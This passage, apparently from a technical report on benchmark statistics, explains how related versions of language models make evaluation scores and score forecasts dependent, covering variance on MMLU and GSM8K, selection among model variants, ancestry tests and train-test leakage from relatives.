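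The difference comes from the sizes of the tests. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and GSM8K about 1,300, so MMLU dominates when the questions are pooled, but GSM8K counts for half of the average of the two scores. Because GSM8K is shorter, its score depends much more on which questions it happens to include, and it accounts for 91% of the random variation in the average. The versions correlate at 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. When Yang and Chen imagined drawing new MMLU subjects instead of new questions, the correlation for the average score rose to 0.92. An analyst therefore has to calculate the correlation for the particular score and source of chance being considered.

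Related versions also give a developer fewer independent chances of a lucky high score. Yang and Chen consider 27 versions, the number of Llama 4 variants that Meta tested privately before one release. Choosing the best of 27 related versions requires the same correction for selection as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how closely the versions are related. The correction hardly matters for most adjacent models in the rankings, because 391 of 394 gaps between adjacent models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard were not statistically significant even without it.

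Resampling whole base models, each with all of its versions, is one way to allow for dependence when calculating uncertainty. This requires knowing which models are related, which developers don't always disclose. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that can detect shared ancestry from the weights, and reports that the leaked model Miqu 70B was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

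Grouping by base model may not be enough, because successive base models from one developer also resemble each other. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by a kind of fingerprint. The average similarity was 0.33 between a base model and a version tuned from it, 0.25 between successive generations and 0.17 between unrelated models. The first average covers only three pairs, and the fingerprint does not measure benchmark scores. Still, the results suggest that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, for example, should not count as fully separate evidence. Merged models are even harder to group because they can have two or more parents.

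### Leaving a relative in the training data

Relatives cause a different problem when someone tests a forecasting method. Suppose an analyst wants to predict the mathematics score of version 2 of model B. If the data includes version 1, copying its score gives 50, which is correct. If the data contains only A and its versions, copying a score gives 20, which is 30 points too low. The first test shows that the method can copy a relative's score, but not that it can predict the scores of a new base model.

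Knowing which models are related can help predict their scores. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted the scores of 2,934 models using information about which ones were tuned or merged from which others. One of their methods averages the results of a model's close relatives on each question. A more elaborate method assumes that related models have similar skills. On some tasks, it raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignore ancestry.

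When a test model's base has hundreds of versions, the analyst has to remove that base and all its descendants, including merged models, from the training data. Removing only the matching base or instruct family, as Sloth did, is not enough. A random split would almost always leave close relatives of the test models in the training data.

A test of the forecasting method should include the scores of other versions of the same base model only if the developer using the forecast would have them. A developer tuning Llama 3 8B will have scores from the many earlier tuned versions. A new base model has no such scores, so including them in the test would make the forecast look more accurate than it can be.
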